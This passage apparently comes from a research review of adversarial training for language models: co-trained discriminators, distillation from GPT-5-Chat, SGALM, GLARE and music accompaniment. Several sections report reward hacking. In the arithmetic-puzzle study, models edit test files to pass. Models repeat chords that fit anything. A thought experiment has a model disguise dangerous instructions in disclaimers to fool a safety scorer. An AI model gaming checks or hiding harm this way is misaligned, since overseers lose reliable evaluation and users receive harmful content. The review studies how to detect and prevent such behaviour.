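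Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on the same corpus in the ordinary way. Its average score on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while two more passes of ordinary training added less than one point. The gains shrank with each round, as expected when a model approaches a fixed target. The corpus contained conversations produced with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe its answers as human. None of the six tests measures how often a model writes harmful text.

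### Imitating GPT-5

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest large-scale comparison between a discriminator that keeps learning and a fixed one. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which OpenAI offers as a service, so the researchers could collect its answers but not its token probabilities. Those answers served as the reference corpus for design 1.

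The method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), works as follows:

1. Collect GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.
2. Make the discriminator from a copy of the student, adding a small output layer that gives each answer a single score.
3. Warm up both models for one pass over the data. The student trains on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, and the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
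4. For each prompt, have the student write eight answers and score them with the discriminator.
5. Update the student by policy gradient, then update the discriminator on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for two more passes over the data.

The objective is

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(x, y_{\text{student}})\big)\big]$$

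The discriminator therefore compares answers in pairs. The loss is 0.313 if it scores the teacher's answer 2 and the student's 1, and 0.693 if the scores are equal. On the smallest student, this pairwise loss led to a higher final quality score than the original GAN's real-or-fake classification, 48.9 against 47.9.

The policy gradient in step 5 is GRPO, which turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the mean of the eight rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. An answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This scaling helps with a problem that stalled SeqGAN, whose discriminator could give nearly everything the same low reward. It also magnifies noise, so small differences in reward have to reflect real differences between the answers.

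GPT-4o scored the answers to 500 held-out prompts against reference answers of its own. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary training on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
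| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD did better than ordinary training for every student. It also did better on three sets of prompts from other sources, where ordinary training sometimes made the student worse. In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

The largest student's apparent win over its teacher calls for some caution because its answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with the teacher's 329, and the instructions to GPT-4o included rewarding detail. Chi and colleagues also picked the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were not too long.

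These results differ sharply from those of 2018 to 2021, when ordinary training usually did better. One explanation is that a small student cannot copy GPT-5 exactly. Maximum likelihood and GAN training favor the same model when an exact match is possible, but they can favor different ones when it isn't. Chi and colleagues illustrate this with a student that can represent only one peak, learning from a teacher with several. Ordinary training spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on those the student could reach. A student trained with GAD might drop rare harmless answers as easily as rare harmful ones.

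To test the value of co-training, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on the warmed-up student's answers and then froze it. After about 300 steps against this fixed scorer, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With co-training, they saw no such failure over the run of about 2,400 steps. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up, the seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below its score with ordinary training.

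All of this measures how well the students imitated GPT-5-Chat, not whether they wrote less harmful text. A student that copies a carefully trained teacher may learn some of its refusals as well as its mistakes.

### One model in both roles

*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) uses one set of parameters for both the generator and the discriminator. The system, SGALM, generates text by prompting the model with four examples from the corpus to write a new one. It then uses the same model as the discriminator, prompting it to say whether an example is "Real" or "Fake". The discriminator's score is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of the two words.

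Each round has two updates. The first trains the model to distinguish real examples from generated ones, while the generated examples stay fixed. The second uses the policy gradient to make high-scoring examples more likely, while the scores stay fixed. Without this separation, the model could lower its discrimination loss by generating worse examples, or its generation loss by scoring them inaccurately.

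The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on three small collections and tested its accuracy on new problems.

| Method | School mathematics | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.95% | 48.04% | 72.37% |
| Ordinary training | 68.61% | 51.39% | 71.60% |
| SPIN | 69.29% | 48.85% | 71.21% |
| SGALM | 72.71% | 53.02% | 75.10% |
| SGALM with two separate models | 72.65% | 51.65% | 76.26% |

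Sharing parameters roughly halved the resources needed for training without a clear loss of accuracy. However, the generator and discriminator roles became unbalanced. Before training, the model gave both real and generated examples an average score of about 0.99. After one round, real examples still scored above 0.9, but generated ones scored below 0.2. Training could continue because, as in GRPO, SGALM standardised the rewards within each batch.

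Variety was limited in places, with 28% of the generated mathematics problems starting with a bakery. Wu and colleagues argue that this isn't mode collapse, because the problems diverged after the opening and the original model showed a similar tendency.

The tests covered reasoning and programming, so SGALM's gains don't show whether it would reduce harmful text. Sharing parameters could also be a drawback for safety, because a model that doesn't recognise a kind of harm when it writes may not recognise it when it judges either.

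### Rewarding answers that are both correct and natural

Discriminators can also work alongside another reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained models on tasks where a program can check the answer. Such checks are incomplete. A model may repair a faulty program by rewriting all of it, or pass a test by changing the test. Their reward is

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y) \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

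where $c$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a co-trained discriminator's estimate that the answer came from a set of demonstrations. The function $\phi$ selects the part or summary of the answer that the discriminator receives. Because the two parts multiply, a natural-looking wrong answer earns nothing, and an answer that passes the check earns little if it looks unlike the demonstrations.

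In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human programmers' edits. A model trained on the check alone was similarly accurate but tended to rewrite whole functions. In story writing, where the check was another language model, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. A model trained on that check alone won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

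The third task is the most relevant to a flawed harm classifier. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also pass by editing the test file. When trained to pass the test without the discriminator, it cheated in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated in 1%, and the share of puzzles solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues think the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the original model's phrases.

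Cheating briefly increased around step 30 of training and then fell. The formula for the best discriminator suggests why it fell. About 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. If cheating made up 90% of the model's passing answers, the best discriminator would give a cheating answer a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. A trick therefore gets a lower score as the model uses it more often. By the same formula, the pressure against cheating should disappear once cheating falls to 10%, the rate in the demonstrations, so the formula doesn't explain the drop to 1%.

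For harmful text, a harm classifier could replace the check, combining designs 1 and 2. In the earlier example, training against a fixed classifier made the veiled insult V dominate the output because the classifier misclassified it as harmless. A discriminator with a corpus that never contains V would give it a score near zero once V became common enough to learn from. Damani and colleagues tested programs, stories and puzzles, so whether this works for insults remains open. They caution that their method won't always prevent cheating such as editing a test file, which is much easier to spot than a veiled insult.

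### Keeping the discriminator from getting too far ahead

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GLARE*, applied design 1 to forecasting how a meeting will continue. The generator receives the first part of a transcript and a question under discussion, then writes the next several speakers' turns. The discriminator compares the real continuation with several generated ones and minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{real}}}}{e^{s_{\text{real}}} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

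where each $s$ is a score. GLARE limits the discriminator in two ways. It has three billion parameters against the generator's seven billion, and training updates only small added sets of weights and the layer that produces the score. A seven-billion-parameter discriminator learned to separate real from generated text much faster, which could leave the generator without useful feedback. Huang and colleagues compared the two sizes only by their training losses, but Chi and colleagues had found that larger discriminators led to slightly worse students.

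GLARE also uses a KL penalty, and its discriminator always trains on the generator's latest output. When Huang and colleagues froze the discriminator instead, its scores for generated text rose far above its scores for the real continuation, and training collapsed.

In pairwise comparisons with four alternatives, including the real continuation, human judges preferred GLARE's output 66% of the time for usefulness and 70% for human-likeness. The figures for ordinary training were 58% and 55%. Against the real continuation alone, GLARE's output won 28% of the time for usefulness and 17% for human-likeness. The judges knew roughly how each meeting had turned out, so their ratings of human-likeness partly reflected whether the output matched the outcome. Neither rating measures harm, and a realistic forecast of a hostile meeting could well include insults.

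What the discriminator receives as input also affects stability. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Summaries of plot, style and tone worked better. When the aim is to detect harmful text, however, a summary could omit the only harmful sentence.

### Learning to look safe

A GAN that generates images succeeds when its output is indistinguishable from real images, because only appearance matters. A language model's answers must be safe as well as appear safe, but the model's reward depends only on how safe the scoring model rates them. Training could therefore teach the language model to hide harm instead of avoiding it.

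Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with open instructions 50% of the time, a refusal 40% of the time, and the same instructions wrapped in warnings and disclaimers 10% of the time. The scorer rejects the open instructions but rates the other two answers equally. If training removes the open instructions and keeps the other two answers in the same proportion, refusals rise to 80% and disguised instructions to 20%. Harmful answers fall from 60% to 20% of the total, but the scorer misses all those that remain, and these disguised answers are twice as common as before. If the reference corpus consists mostly of long, helpful answers, the discriminator may score the disguised instructions higher than a short refusal, and further training would make them more common.

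Zhang and colleagues raise a related problem with RLGAF. The discriminator learns to tell generated answers from real ones, which is only a proxy for what its designers want. Once the generator writes good answers, the discriminator can still tell them from real ones by some hidden, irrelevant feature, and the generator will then train on that feature. To address this, they train the discriminator on far fewer examples than the generator. This may stop the discriminator from learning irrelevant details, but could also stop it from learning to recognise subtle harm.

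In theory, design 1 overcomes the objection, because a generator that matches a harmless corpus exactly would not produce disguised harm. In practice, a discriminator has limited capacity and data, so co-training may not find each disguise soon enough.

### Whether co-training closes the gaps

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes would come next. Fixed reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody. The model learned to score highly by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything. This happened despite a KL penalty, a bonus for less predictable choices and a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

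The researchers then added a discriminator to distinguish the generator's chord sequences from real ones. It received only the chords, so the fixed reward models were still needed to score how well the chords suited the melody. The extra reward was $-\log(1 - D(y))$, where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that chord sequence $y$ is real.

To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator, the system updated it once for every five generator updates during the first 200 steps. After that, the system updated the discriminator only when the extra reward, averaged over the last three generator updates, was above 1, which meant the generator was fooling the discriminator fairly well. For a single sequence, an extra reward of 1 corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63.

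In simulations with recorded melodies, including some from a collection that the model had not trained on, the discriminator restored variety without making the chords fit less well. The comparison model lacked the discriminator but had the same other rewards and penalties, so the improvement very likely came from the discriminator. However, the measure of variety relied on part of one of the reward models, so it was not fully independent.

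Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They gave it the highest average rating on all three questions, and its lead over an earlier system was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. One said the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But the earlier system had also trained on less data and lacked the bonus for less predictable choices, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

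This supports the claim that co-training can close a gap left by a fixed reward, as do the results with GPT-5's answers, the arithmetic puzzles and the meetings. But in each case the exploit became common and left an obvious trace, such as repeated chords, very long answers or an edited test file. A discriminator can learn such a pattern from a few batches. A wrong drug dose in an otherwise ordinary medical answer leaves almost no trace, and if it appears once in 100,000 answers, the discriminator may never train on an example. Detecting it requires someone who knows the right dose, and therefore the same costly labels as design 3.

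The result also depends on when training stops, because the discriminator learns to catch an exploit only after the generator has started using it. The generator keeps any exploits that the discriminator has not learned to catch by the end of training. In the puzzle experiment, a model saved around step 30 would have cheated much more often than one saved later.
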